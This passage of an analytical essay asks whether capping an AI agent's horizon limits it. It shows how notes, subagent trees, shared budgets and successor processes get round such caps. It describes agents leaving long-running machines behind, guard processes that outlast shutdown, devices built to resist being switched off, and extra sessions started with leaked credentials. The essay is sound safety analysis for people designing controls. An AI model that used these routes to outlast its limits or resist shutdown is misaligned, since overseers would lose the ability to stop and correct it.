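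The new agents solved between 34 and 46 per cent of the tasks without the log or notes, depending on the model, and between 44 and 53 per cent with them. Deleting the notes mostly made the agents spend longer rediscovering what the first agent had done. One model needed a median of 99 logged actions and observations when it had only the code, compared with 41 to 55 when it had the log or notes.

The overall success rates include some easy cases. At 61 of the 181 points, the code already contained a working fix, and the new agent only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases that KC and Budathoki class as simply unfinished, agents given only the code succeeded 14 to 24 per cent of the time, and the best form of handover raised this to between 24 and 28 per cent. No agent in the comparison started from untouched code, so the results can't separate the value of the inherited changes from the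 new agent's ability to solve the task from scratch. Every new agent also received the original task description, so the experiment tested what happens when the records are lost but the goal is still known.

The 61 finished fixes are the clearest example of progress stored in the world. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) formalizes how this works. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other observation earlier. For example, a reader who always folds the corner of a page when stopping can tell from the fold that they once saw the page unfolded. Martin and colleagues prove that if a history contains an artifact, the agent can drop at least one earlier observation from it without losing any information about what it will observe next.

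They also trained simple agents to find a goal in a grid, with and without a visible path on the floor. An agent with 16 adjustable numbers per action that could see the shortest path did better than an agent with 64 that couldn't. The researchers drew that path in advance, which makes it closer to a plan than to a memory, but they also found the effect when the agents formed the path as they moved, without intending to leave themselves a message. Similarly, if the courier's wheels leave tracks, a run that finds tracks on its left and clean floor on its right can tell which way the last run was going, even after someone has torn up the pad.

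In the compiler project, deleting every progress file would have left the code, its version history, the failing tests and the fixed prompt. The next session would have lacked the lists of failed approaches and taken longer to work out the state of the project, but it would still have had a goal and work to do. Changing the prompt would have done more to stop the project than deleting the progress files, unless another file in the store also stated the goal.

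An overseer could go further and undo each run's changes to the environment, for example by returning the code to its original version. This stops progress from accumulating, but it also discards the work, so it suits tests better than jobs that people want done. Outside software, changes often can't be undone, as with an email that has already been sent.

### What still limits a run with notes

A run cap doesn't stop this route, because bridging the gap between runs is what persistent memory is for. The compiler's sessions were short compared with the project, and the loop simply started new ones. (An agent that can schedule its own restarts doesn't even need somebody else's loop.)

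Decision caps and clock caps limit long-range planning only if they apply to whoever writes the plan. A courier that can see five steps ahead has no grounds for writing "right, 40 to go" from the starting cell, but it can follow that entry once it exists. In Anthropic's harness, the initialising agent wrote the plan with no limit on how far ahead it could think, so capping only the later sessions would not have limited the long-range planning. Even if every run is capped, a person can still write the plan.

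Capping an agent's objective at the end of the current run removes its own reason to help later runs. If writing on the pad takes a step and earns nothing, the courier won't do it. If the instructions reward updating the pad, writing serves the current run's objective, and the cap no longer discourages it. Whether a capped agent keeps notes therefore depends on what people ask it to do, and most developers of long-running agents ask for notes.

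A training cap can prevent an agent from learning to keep notes by trial and error, since a note usually helps later. Peshkin and colleagues trained their agents on the reward from the rest of each trial. With a five-step cap, the cart would have got no credit for setting its bit if the reward was more than five steps away. But a developer can reward a note as soon as the agent writes it, as a MONA overseer would, so that the credit arrives within the cap even if the note is for a run that starts next week. The developer can also use a model that has already learned to follow instructions.

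## Subagents: dividing a long task into many short ones

An agent can keep every run short by starting other agents, called subagents, and giving each one part of its task. The orchestrator is the agent that divides the task and combines the results. A subagent can start its own subagents, so the runs form a tree with the orchestrator at the top.

### Total work and the longest chain

Suppose each agent can take at most 50 steps, and every agent above the bottom level starts ten subagents. Three levels then contain 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 agents, which can take 5,550 steps in total. A fourth level raises the totals to 1,111 agents and 55,550 steps, though no agent takes more than 50.

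These figures count the total work. The minimum time the tree needs to finish depends on the longest chain of steps that must run one after another, which can be much shorter. If the subagents at each level work in parallel, the longest chain in the three-level tree is at most 150 steps, 50 for each level. If every subagent has to wait for the previous one's result, the chain can include all 5,550. The run cap limits neither the total work nor the longest chain, because an extra level adds to both.

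Much depends on how the cap treats waiting. If it counts only the steps an agent takes itself, an orchestrator can wait a month for its subagents and still have most of its 50 steps left. If it counts elapsed time, and every subagent has to report before its parent's run ends, the whole tree must finish within the orchestrator's own limit. That bounds the longest chain, but any number of subagents can still work at once. (It also fails if a subagent can carry on after its parent has stopped.)

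### Subagents as options

For an orchestrator, a subagent works much like an option, a long step with its own policy and stopping rule. The orchestrator makes a single choice to create the subagent, which then takes many steps. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models direct other agents, describes what the orchestrator specifies when it creates a subagent: a role, a model, a set of tools, and a prompt or local context. These determine how the subagent behaves, and its run ends when it reports back.

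Subagents are more flexible than the options in a standard planner. The planner chooses from a fixed set, but an orchestrator can write a new kind of subagent whenever the task needs one. Subagents can also run at the same time.

Delegation extends how far a planner can reach. Suppose a parcel must travel forty cells to the far desk in the courier's corridor, and each agent can look only five choices ahead. An orchestrator splits the journey at the twentieth cell and gives each half to a foreman. Each foreman splits its half into four legs of five cells and gives each leg to a courier, which makes five moves. The orchestrator looks two choices ahead, each foreman four and each courier five, so the parcel travels 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 cells. With five choices at every level, three levels could cover 125 cells and four could cover 625.

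When the orchestrator chooses the twentieth cell, it is already planning the whole journey in very coarse units. To prefer that cell to the near desk, it has to predict that the second foreman can get the parcel from there to the far desk, and count the reward of 10 at the end. By Ward and colleagues' test, the orchestrator intends the delivery, but a courier rewarded for moving the parcel five cells does not, and it may have no information that a desk exists.

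### How errors compound

Short runs would be little use on a long task if mistakes accumulated. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, has about a 0.004 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting 1,000 steps right in a row. Wang and colleagues give this compounding as a reason why agents that are reliable on short tasks fail almost completely on longer ones. Dividing the work doesn't help by itself, because a thousand equally reliable agents taking one step each have the same chance of making no mistakes.

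Division does make it cheap to check each piece before the next one depends on it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, check by voting. Several agents answer the same small question independently until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right one with probability

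1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 0.99 and a required lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong result at each step falls from one in a hundred to about one in a million. A thousand steps then succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time, and each step takes roughly three answers. Raising the required lead by one vote makes an error about 99 times rarer, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

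Voting is practical only if the pieces are small. If each agent does 1,000 steps before a vote, hardly any attempt is right from beginning to end, so the agents must make an enormous number of attempts before correct ones build up a lead. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, reaching the same lead takes about 23,000 times as much computation as it does when the agents vote on every step.

### A million moves

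Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In an earlier study they cite, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero. Meyerson and colleagues used twenty disks, which take at least 1,048,575 moves.

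Each agent made one move. Its prompt contained the current position of the disks, the previous move and a general strategy for the puzzle, and it had to return the next move and the resulting position. The next agent started from that position. All the agents used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model by 2025 standards. An answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted.

The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than about 750 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Short answers were wrong about one time in a thousand, but beyond about 700 tokens the error rate rose to around one in ten, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. Discarding these answers mattered most at steps where the agents tended to make the same mistake, because voting can't remove an error that most voters share, though one step still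 needed eighteen rounds of votes.

The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. No agent had planned further than one move.

The foresight was in the strategy, which the researchers put into every prompt. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one, and they note that the models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody supplies it. They also decided beforehand what counted as a step. So the experiment is strong evidence that agents with a horizon of one step can carry out a very long plan, but it doesn't show whether they could have divided up the problem themselves. In a preliminary test on multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues had agents repeatedly split each problem into two simpler ones and vote on the best split. They call the results promising.

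They also see a safety benefit in this kind of design. An agent with one small job needs little information or access, which makes it easier to confine and audit, and agents that work separately have less chance to collude. These are reasons to trust each agent, but they don't make the plan any safer, and an agent that sees only its own step is poorly placed to object to the plan's outcome.

### Moonshot's agent swarm

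In the Hanoi system, people decided how to divide the task. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how the company trained a model to divide tasks itself. The model acts as an orchestrator that can create subagents and give them tasks, an arrangement Moonshot calls an agent swarm.

Reinforcement learning changed only the orchestrator. The subagents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treated their outputs as observations, like web search results. Moonshot chose this because it is hard to judge each subagent's work from the final answer, which may be right despite a subagent's mistake or wrong despite good work by nearly all of them.

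The reward had three parts: one for the quality of the final result, one for starting subagents and one for the share of subtasks that subagents finished. Without the reward for starting subagents, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. With it, the orchestrator could get reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the third part rewarded only finished subtasks. Moonshot reduced the second and third parts to zero as training went on.

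Moonshot limits these runs by their critical steps, a measure of the longest chain. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents that work in parallel. The count for a stage is the orchestrator's own steps, usually one, plus the steps of the slowest subagent in the group:

critical steps = Σₜ (orchestrator's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest subagent in stage t)

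Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start ten subagents, of which nine need 20 steps and one needs 50. The total is 231 steps, but only 51 are critical. If the orchestrator splits the longest job evenly between two subagents, the critical steps fall to 26 and the total stays the same. A limit on critical steps therefore rewards the orchestrator for spreading work over more agents. This suits a developer who wants fast answers, but using it as a safety limit would encourage larger swarms.

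On a test of collecting many facts from the web, scored with penalties for both missing and wrong items, the swarm got 79.0 per cent and a single agent got 72.8. The swarm also finished up to 4.5 times faster. According to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, the saving in critical steps grew as the target score rose.

How much of the improvement comes from dividing the task is less clear. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.5*, reports scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. A single agent scored 60.6, the same agent with software to manage its context scored 74.9, and the swarm scored 78.4. Context management therefore closes most of the gap without any subagents, so on this evidence speed is a stronger argument for a swarm than accuracy.

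*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of trained orchestrators, lists up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. At those maximums, the average is 15 steps per subagent for K2.5 and about 13 for K2.6. The extra capacity came from more agents, so a cap on the length of each run would not have limited the growth.

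### A search by 950 agents

In a larger case in September 2026, Anthropic's biologists had Claude search public DNA databases for new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out roughly 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One of these was a previously unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its function is not yet known, but it has a repeating pattern of DNA similar to that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence behind modern gene editing.

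The agents delegated work to one another during the search. A supervising agent sent another to examine a stretch of DNA beside an unusual group of the enzymes, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. The second agent read the sequence as plain letters, noticed the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for people to review. The original prompt pointed the agents towards undescribed neighbouring genes and did not mention repeats. The search used over 210 million tokens, an average of about 220,000 per agent.

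People disagree about how much of the direction came from the agents. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding and that he had shared it with Claude on a private account. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he raises the possibility that the model was trained on this material, but thinks it more plausible that people brought far more knowledge and guidance to the search than the word "autonomous" suggests. He does not claim that Anthropic took his work deliberately.

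Outside scientists also disagreed. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors were senior experts, and said such agents excel at grunt work when experts direct them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought letting the agents judge what was interesting was a real shift.

The disagreement that matters for horizon caps is over who did the long-range planning. If the biologists chose the database, the filters and the signs of a promising candidate, they did the planning, like the dispatcher who laid tokens along the corridor. If an orchestrator worked these out from a short prompt, it did most of the planning itself. A cap on the length of each agent's run would have applied in the same way in either case. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by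 Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites session transcripts in which Claude recognises the repeats by reading the DNA directly. The transcripts are good evidence of who spotted the pattern, but weaker evidence of who designed the search.

### Where division fails

A search through thousands of separate candidates is close to ideal for subagents, because one candidate rarely affects another. Many tasks suit subagents less well. The Hanoi puzzle, for example, can be split into a million pieces, but each move depends on the position the last one left, so extra agents can check moves but can't shorten the sequence. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of long tasks, define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires, whatever system attempts it. By that definition, dividing the decisions among agents doesn't shorten the horizon.

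Other tasks interfere with one another. When Wang and colleagues combined several independent jobs into one, the combined job took more steps than the separate jobs did in total. For example, a robot arm that had stacked some cubes and moved on to other objects might have to go back to check that the stack was still standing. They also describe failures in the plan itself, such as an agent that deleted the backup of a database before it had finished moving the data. Voting on each step would not have caught this mistake, because an agent asked only to delete the backup could do so correctly.

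Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no workable division, or have one that would take too much computation to find. Work that depends on a new idea is a likely example, because nobody can list its steps in advance.

Even when a task divides well, coordinating the agents takes effort. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, describes a common team of an orchestrator, workers and a critic that reviews their output. It recommends this team only when the task splits into parallel parts, when mistakes are hard to undo, or when a single agent can't reliably reach the quality needed. For simple sequential tasks, it considers a single agent that reviews its own work more efficient. It also warns that orchestrators split tasks too finely and lose context between the parts. The handbook gives no measurements to support this advice,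 but the advice is consistent with Liu's finding that a chain of agents passing short notes learned more slowly than one agent with the whole history.

Isolation can also hide mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) uses the term "atomic decomposition" for giving each agent only the current state and asking for one move. Discarding the history stops old mistakes from confusing the agent. But if a wrong position gets through the vote, the next agent treats it as correct because it has no record that could reveal the error.

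Anthropic's experience suggests that some of these difficulties shrink as models improve. Describing its hosted agent service, Anthropic writes that deciding which of many working environments to send work to is harder than operating in one, and that earlier models couldn't do it. Developers therefore can't rely on poor coordination as a lasting safeguard.

### Limits on agents, levels and budgets

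An overseer can restrict delegation by limiting each agent, the depth of the delegation tree or the resources of the whole tree. The table shows these limits applied to agents that each stop after 50 steps of their own.

| Limit | Total steps | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps per agent, nothing else | No limit | No limit |
| Also at most three levels | No limit if one action can start a whole group | 127,550 |
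| Also at most ten subagents per agent | 5,550 | 5,550, or 150 if subagents work side by side |
| 50 steps per agent and a shared budget of 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The depth limit still allows long chains of steps. An orchestrator can use each of its 50 steps to start a subagent and wait for it, and each subagent can do the same, so three levels can produce a chain of 127,550 steps. In Moonshot's design, one action can start a group of subagents, so the total has no upper bound unless something also limits group size. A depth limit would not constrain the Hanoi system, because an ordinary program called its agents one after another and none of them started a subagent.

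A shared budget would have stopped that system, which needed at least three answers for each of 1,048,575 moves. For a budget to hold, every agent has to pay for its subagents out of its own allowance:

steps an agent takes itself + allowances it gives its subagents ≤ its own allowance

If every agent follows this rule, the whole tree can't use more than the top agent's allowance, however many levels it has. This limit fails if each subagent receives a copy of its parent's allowance instead of a share. An orchestrator with 1,000 steps could then start ten subagents with 1,000 each, and each of those could do the same.

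The accounting also has to cover every way of starting an agent. Anthropic describes an earlier design in which the code Claude wrote ran in the same place as the access credentials. An attacker who tricked the model into revealing the credentials could have started new, unrestricted sessions and delegated work to them. Anthropic responded by keeping the credentials where that code can't reach them. A budget needs similar protection, or an agent that runs out of steps can get more by starting a new session.

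Even a sound budget limits how much work a tree of subagents does without limiting how far ahead it plans. A tree that takes one of its 1,000 steps each day lasts for almost three years. The unit of the budget matters too, because a single step may start a program and wait hours for the result. The budget also has to be large enough for the biggest job people want done, and one that allowed the enzyme search would allow any other project of 210 million tokens.

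### Which caps delegation gets past

A cap on steps per run is the easiest to bypass by delegating, because each new subagent gets a fresh allowance. A cap on decisions works little better unless it covers the whole tree of subagents. Five choices at each level multiply into hundreds of primitive steps, as they do when options contain other options.

A clock cap on the orchestrator is harder to get past if, as with options, its model records how long subagents take. But subagents can bring a large job within the cap by working in parallel, which a single sequence of options can't do. The three-level tree of 111 agents can finish 5,550 steps of work in 150 steps of world time, so a planner with a clock cap of 150 can plan for the finished result. It still can't plan for outcomes more than 150 steps away.

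An objective cap has to apply to the orchestrator as well as to its subagents. Even when each courier's goal ends with its own five-cell leg, the relay still works if the orchestrator's goal extends to the far desk. The episode also has to end at a fixed time. If it ended after a set number of the orchestrator's steps, results that arrive weeks later could still count.

The reach of a training cap again depends on what counts as a step. Moonshot's training treats a subagent's whole run as an observation for the orchestrator, so a rule that credits each choice with rewards from the next five orchestrator steps can cover hundreds of subagent steps. A frozen subagent does not learn during this training, and a limit on how its own earlier training assigned credit does not restrict how the orchestrator learns to use it.

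## Successor processes: what a short-lived planner leaves running

A successor process is anything an agent starts that continues to act after the agent's own run or horizon ends. An orchestrator usually waits for its subagents and uses their results, but an agent may never return to a successor process. A simple example is a scheduled job that copies a set of files every night until someone cancels it. A deployed program, such as a website that takes orders, responds to whatever its visitors do. A trained model can make decisions in situations its maker never considered, and a new agent can have a much longer planning horizon than the agent that created it.

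A nightly copying job doesn't plan, and it has long-range effects only because it repeats. A new agent with a longer horizon can make plans that its maker could not have made. If short-horizon agents sometimes create agents with longer horizons, capping the original agent's horizon does not limit how far ahead the agents it creates can plan.

### From a short-sighted maker to a far-sighted helper

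The argument that this can happen runs as follows. The agent's "window" is the stretch of time its horizon covers.

1. A short-sighted agent counts only outcomes inside its window.
2. A far-sighted helper sometimes brings the agent more reward inside that window, after costs, than any other helper it could create.
3. Nothing that happens after the window counts against creating the helper.
4. The agent therefore sometimes creates a far-sighted helper, which continues to act after the window closes.

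A short-horizon agent can produce long-range outcomes through a long-lived helper without wanting the helper to be long-lived. By Ward and colleagues' test, whatever the helper does after the agent's planning window is a side effect of the agent's choice, though the helper itself may intend it.

### A machine that outlasts the window

Suppose the courier robot counts only the rewards of the next five steps and can build a sorting machine beside the corridor. The machine starts immediately and adds 1 to the robot's reward at each step, for a total of 5 over those steps. The robot builds the machine if doing so subtracts 3 from its reward, for a net gain of 2, but not if it subtracts 6, for a net loss of 1.

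| Machine | Cost | Net reward within five steps | From the sixth step on | Does the robot build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after five steps | 3 | 2 | Nothing | Yes |
| Runs for ever | 3 | 2 | Earns 1 per step | Yes |
| Runs for ever and starts to shake the building apart | 3 | 2 | Does damage worth 100 per step | Yes |
| Runs for ever | 6 | −1 | Earns 1 per step | No |

The planner ignores effects that come after its window, so it has no reason to make the long investment or avoid the delayed harm. An agent with no window and a discount factor of 0.9 would choose differently in both cases. It would value the endless earnings at 10 and pay 6 for them. If its reward function counted the damage, it would value that damage at about −590 and refuse to build the shaking machine at any price.

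Suppose the robot could add a timer that stops the machine after five steps. If adding the timer lowers the net reward from 2 to 1.9, the robot leaves it out. If the timer doesn't affect the reward, the robot has no preference. If instead the machine needed a larger battery to run past the fifth step, and adding it lowered the reward, the robot would leave out the larger battery. Whether the machine runs past the window therefore depends on which design lowers the reward less. In software, that is often the design that keeps going, because a server or a repeating job normally runs until someone stops it.

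Limiting an agent's objective to a fixed window removes a motive for long plans, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid long-lasting effects. Because the agent is indifferent to what happens after the window, it has no reason to shut down the processes it leaves running, even if a safety designer might have hoped it would.

### Which agents ignore what comes later

Under an objective cap, the agent counts only outcomes inside its window, by definition. The same is true under a clock cap if the planner has no value estimate. If the planner does estimate value at the edge of its search, a machine that is still earning at the fifth step makes the final state more valuable, and the robot may pay well over 5 for the machine.

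An agent that can plan only a limited number of decisions ahead can still take the distant future into account, because starting a successor is a single decision however long the successor runs. Even a planner that looks one decision ahead can count everything its model predicts the successor will earn, which gives it a reason to prefer one that runs for a long time.

A run cap can give a planner an even stronger motive to start a successor. Suppose the courier looks fifty steps ahead but has to halt after five moves, and knows that nobody will restart it. It can't reach the far desk itself, but it can start another robot that will. The courier intends the delivery and starts the second robot specifically to get it made.

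If training counts only the reward from a limited number of steps, it ignores any reward a successor produces later, so it doesn't directly teach an agent to build for the distant future. Training can still reinforce building a machine that produces reward immediately and then keeps running. A trained agent may also have goals that extend beyond the steps its training rewarded, as Carlsmith warned.

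### When a far-sighted helper is worth having

A far-sighted helper often serves a short-sighted maker badly, because it gives up early rewards for later ones. Suppose the courier can send out a helper robot and counts only what the helper earns in the next five steps. A helper that plans fifty steps ahead heads for the far desk and earns nothing within those five steps. The courier therefore sends a helper that plans five steps ahead, which delivers to the near desk and earns 1.

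If the dispatcher places a token worth 2 on the fifth cell to the right, both helpers drive right and collect it. The courier now has no reason to prefer the short-sighted helper, so it sends whichever takes fewer resources, which could easily be the far-sighted one. Similarly, an agent that needs help may use fewer resources by starting a general-purpose model trained for long projects than by building a narrower one for the job.

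A long-lived successor can also fulfil commitments that a short-lived agent can't. Suppose a neighbour offers the courier 4 now in return for a year of floor cleaning. The courier has no reason to clean anything after the fifth step, so the neighbour has little reason to rely on its promise. But the courier can spend 3 on a machine that will clean for a year, hand it over and keep 1. The neighbour supplied the long-range goal, much as the dispatcher did with the tokens. The cap on the courier's objective didn't prevent the deal because the payment arrived inside the window.

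A far-sighted helper does better within a short window only if its early actions suit its maker and it is cheaper, more capable or better placed to bargain. Nobody has measured how often those conditions hold, but they seem more likely in an economy full of capable, general-purpose agents than in a corridor with two desks.

### What could deter the maker

Only events inside the window can deter the agent. A successor might compete with its maker for the same parcels, for example, or block the corridor before the fifth step. An overseer can also deter the robot. If the overseer would disapprove as soon as the robot started building, and the disapproval would lower its reward by more than 2, the robot won't build the machine. Approval in MONA works the same way.

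Designers could instead make the reward function penalize starting successors. A penalty of 3 would turn the net gain of 2 into a loss of 1. However, it is hard to define what to penalize. A rule that covers everything with lasting effects would also cover a propped-open door, while a rule that covers only new agents would miss the sorting machine. Limiting the agent's own power is not a full substitute for this penalty. Stuart Armstrong found in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that penalties defined on an agent's own abilities can miss what its creations do.

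An agent may also act for a later process because it is unsure of its own position. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, illustrates this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player normally does better by defecting than by cooperating. In the post's version, neither player knows whether its action will be swapped with the other's. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the possible swap gives each an expected payoff of 0.5. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does, even for a player that cares only about its own immediate payoff.

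By the same reasoning, a courier that can't tell whether it is the run that builds a machine or the run that inherits it has a selfish reason to build a good one. This kind of uncertainty could make an agent avoid leaving harm behind, but it could also make a short-sighted agent invest in the future, which the cap was supposed to prevent.

### Whether the deadline passes to the successor

There is a good argument against expecting a short-horizon agent to create far-sighted successors. An agent creates a successor to serve its own goal. If that goal is to earn as much as possible by the fifth step, a successor designed to serve it has no reason to act after that step. An agent that copies itself also copies its deadline. A careful agent designing a new successor has a reason to include the deadline, because a successor without one might give up earnings before the fifth step to pursue earnings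 after it.

This argument works better for a deadline that is part of the goal than for limits that people impose from outside. Holtman makes this point about safety interlocks, which halt an agent when someone presses a stop button, a set time has passed or the agent becomes too powerful. An agent builds a sub-agent to improve its score on its reward function. Copying the interlocks would not improve that score, so the sub-agent is unlikely to have them. A run cap is also an outside limit, so the successor probably won't inherit it.

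The power-limiting interlock offers some protection, because it measures what the agent and its sub-agents could achieve together. If their projected power is too high, it can stop the agent before the first sub-agent is built. But if their combined power crosses the threshold only after the sub-agent has started, the interlock stops only the agent, and the sub-agent keeps running. In 2021, Holtman considered the general problem of stopping every possible sub-agent in an emergency unsolved.

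Even a deadline included in the goal can get lost when a planner passes the goal to a helper. A helper told to "deliver as many parcels as possible" may behave the same for five steps as one told to "deliver as many parcels as possible by the fifth step", in which case its maker loses nothing by leaving out the deadline. If the successor is a newly trained model, its maker may also lack exact control over which goal it learns, as human developers do.

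The inheritance argument therefore shows that a short-sighted agent has no general motive to extend its successor's horizon. The agent has a motive to shorten that horizon only when a longer one would leave the agent worse off within its own planning horizon.

### Fixed deadlines and rolling windows

It also matters whether the deadline stays in the same place. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, distinguish an agent with a fixed lifetime from one with a constant horizon. If k is the current step and t is the step at which a reward arrives, the two agents give the reward these weights:

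fixed lifetime: 1 if t < m, otherwise 0

constant horizon: 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0

The fixed lifetime ends at step m, like the courier's shift. The constant horizon covers the current step and the next H − 1 steps, so it is a rolling window like that of Holtman's short-horizon planner.

An agent is time-consistent if the passage of time alone never changes its plans. People often aren't. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow. They prove that an agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when the weights it later gives to rewards are its original weights for the remaining steps, all multiplied by the same positive number. An agent with a fixed lifetime meets this condition because its weights never change.

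The economist Robert Strotz is credited with showing in 1955 that geometric discounting, which uses a single discount factor γ, is the only time-consistent rule among those that depend only on how far away a reward is. Let w(n) be the weight of a reward n steps away. One step later, the same reward is n − 1 steps away and has weight w(n − 1). For the plan to stay the same, the ratio of w(n − 1) to w(n) has to be the same for every n, so each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before it and w(n) is proportional to γⁿ. A five-step window fails because a reward five steps away has weight 0 and one step later has weight 1, and no multiplier can turn 0 into 1.

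### The agent that waits for ever

Lattimore and Hutter show how badly a rolling window can fail. At each step, their agent can wait or collect a reward, but it can collect only once. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on.

An agent with a rolling window of two steps compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At the second step, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It always intends to collect at the next step, so it never collects anything. An agent with a fixed deadline after the fifth step waits until the fifth step and collects 5/6. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no deadline, the agent collects 3/4 at the third step.

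*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) gives a human example. A smoker can suffer somewhat by quitting and later die peacefully, or keep smoking and suffer more in a painful death. The best time to quit depends on when the smoker works it out, and it keeps changing, so the smoker never quits.

Such extreme failures may be rare in practice. Lattimore and Hutter note that many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth, which gives them a rolling window, and seldom seem to suffer serious inconsistency. They suggest that most strategic games don't have rewards of this shape. They also prove that an agent loses little by changing its plans if its discount weights change only slightly from step to step, so cutting off a geometric discount far enough ahead does little harm. This result is less reassuring for a tight safety cap, which cuts the discount off much sooner.

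### Successors that bind their makers

An agent that understands its own inconsistency has a reason to create successors, and an agent with a fixed deadline lacks this particular reason. *Being serious about non-commitment* describes the general problem for a person or a government whose discount rate changes with delay. Whoever decides later will not carry out the original plan unless the first decision-maker has committed them to it.

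If the earlier agent with a two-step window expects to wait again at the second step, its best choice without help is to collect 1/2 now. With a device that would collect the reward at the second step whatever the agent then preferred, it would get 2/3, so it would give up as much as 1/6 to start the device.

At the second step, the agent's window has moved to include the reward of 3/4 available at the third step. If the agent expects to collect that reward, it would prefer to switch the device off. The agent at the first step can foresee this, so it has a reason to make the device hard to stop. If people use the same switch, they lose it too. A rolling window can therefore give a self-aware agent an incentive to build successors that resist interference, though only for as long as its current window lasts.

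Lattimore and Hutter suggest that, instead of building a device, an inconsistent agent could treat its future selves as opponents in a game and choose the best action given what they will do. In the waiting example, this produces two stable patterns, one in which the agent is willing to collect on odd steps and one on even steps. Both avoid endless waiting, but the agents at different steps still have to settle on one. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use time-consistent weights from the start.

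A rolling window does have one advantage when successors cause delayed harm. Suppose the courier robot has built the machine that starts shaking the building apart at the sixth step. With a fixed deadline at the fifth step, the damage never matters to the robot. With a rolling window of five steps, the damage enters the window at the second step, so the robot has a reason to switch the machine off before the sixth.

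| | Fixed deadline | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards that count | Those up to a set step | Those in the next few steps, counted from now |
| Plans change as time passes | No | Sometimes |
| Reason to bind its later self | None from the deadline itself | Yes, if it foresees a change of plan |
| Reason to stop a successor's delayed harm | Only if the harm starts before the deadline | Yes, once the harm comes within the window |

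The rolling window loses its advantage if the agent has halted by then, the machine has no switch, or preventing the harm takes longer than the window allows.

### The debate over fixed deadlines

People on online AI alignment forums have debated agents with fixed deadlines, such as one told to earn as much money as it can by tomorrow and then shut itself down. Supporters argue that such an agent has much less reason to gather resources or resist being switched off than one with an endless future. It might hide copies of itself, they argue, but copies with the same goal would have no reason to carry on after the deadline. Supporters generally present a deadline as a way to limit damage rather than prevent it, since an agent can still do harm before the deadline.

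The most direct objection is that a one-day deadline restrains an agent that would need months to gain dangerous power, but not one capable enough to do great damage in an hour. Shortening the horizon can also make a well-meaning agent worse at first, because it starts to use up things people will need later. The agent becomes too short-sighted to be very dangerous only when the horizon falls below some length. That length shrinks as agents get more capable, and nobody knows how to calculate it in advance.

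A deadline also has less effect on a planner that is unsure of the time. Suppose the courier has five steps left but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its clock is fast and it has another 1,000. It then counts rewards from those extra steps at 1 per cent of their value. A machine that yields 1 per step has an expected value of 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 15, so the courier gives up 6 to get it.

Supporters have suggested adding a heavy penalty if the agent is still running after the deadline. This gives the agent a strong reason to shut down if it is certain it can, but if it is uncertain, the penalty may also give it a reason to leave another process running. With a penalty of 5,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance that shutdown fails, the agent expects to lose 5. It would then accept a loss of 3 to create a guard process that makes sure the shutdown works, and the guard would still be running after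 the agent had stopped. A smaller penalty weakens both this incentive and the incentive to shut down.

### Agents with a schedule

The successors in use today are mostly ordinary. ChatBotKit, a company that sells tools for building agents, limits each run to fifteen minutes. An agent that doesn't finish can try again moments or days later in a new conversation, without the assumptions of the earlier one. ChatBotKit presents this as an advantage because the agent has to check the current state of the world each time. The customer sets how often a trigger starts a new run. A trigger that fires every fifteen minutes would start 96 runs a day, enough for the agent to work almost continuously despite the cap.

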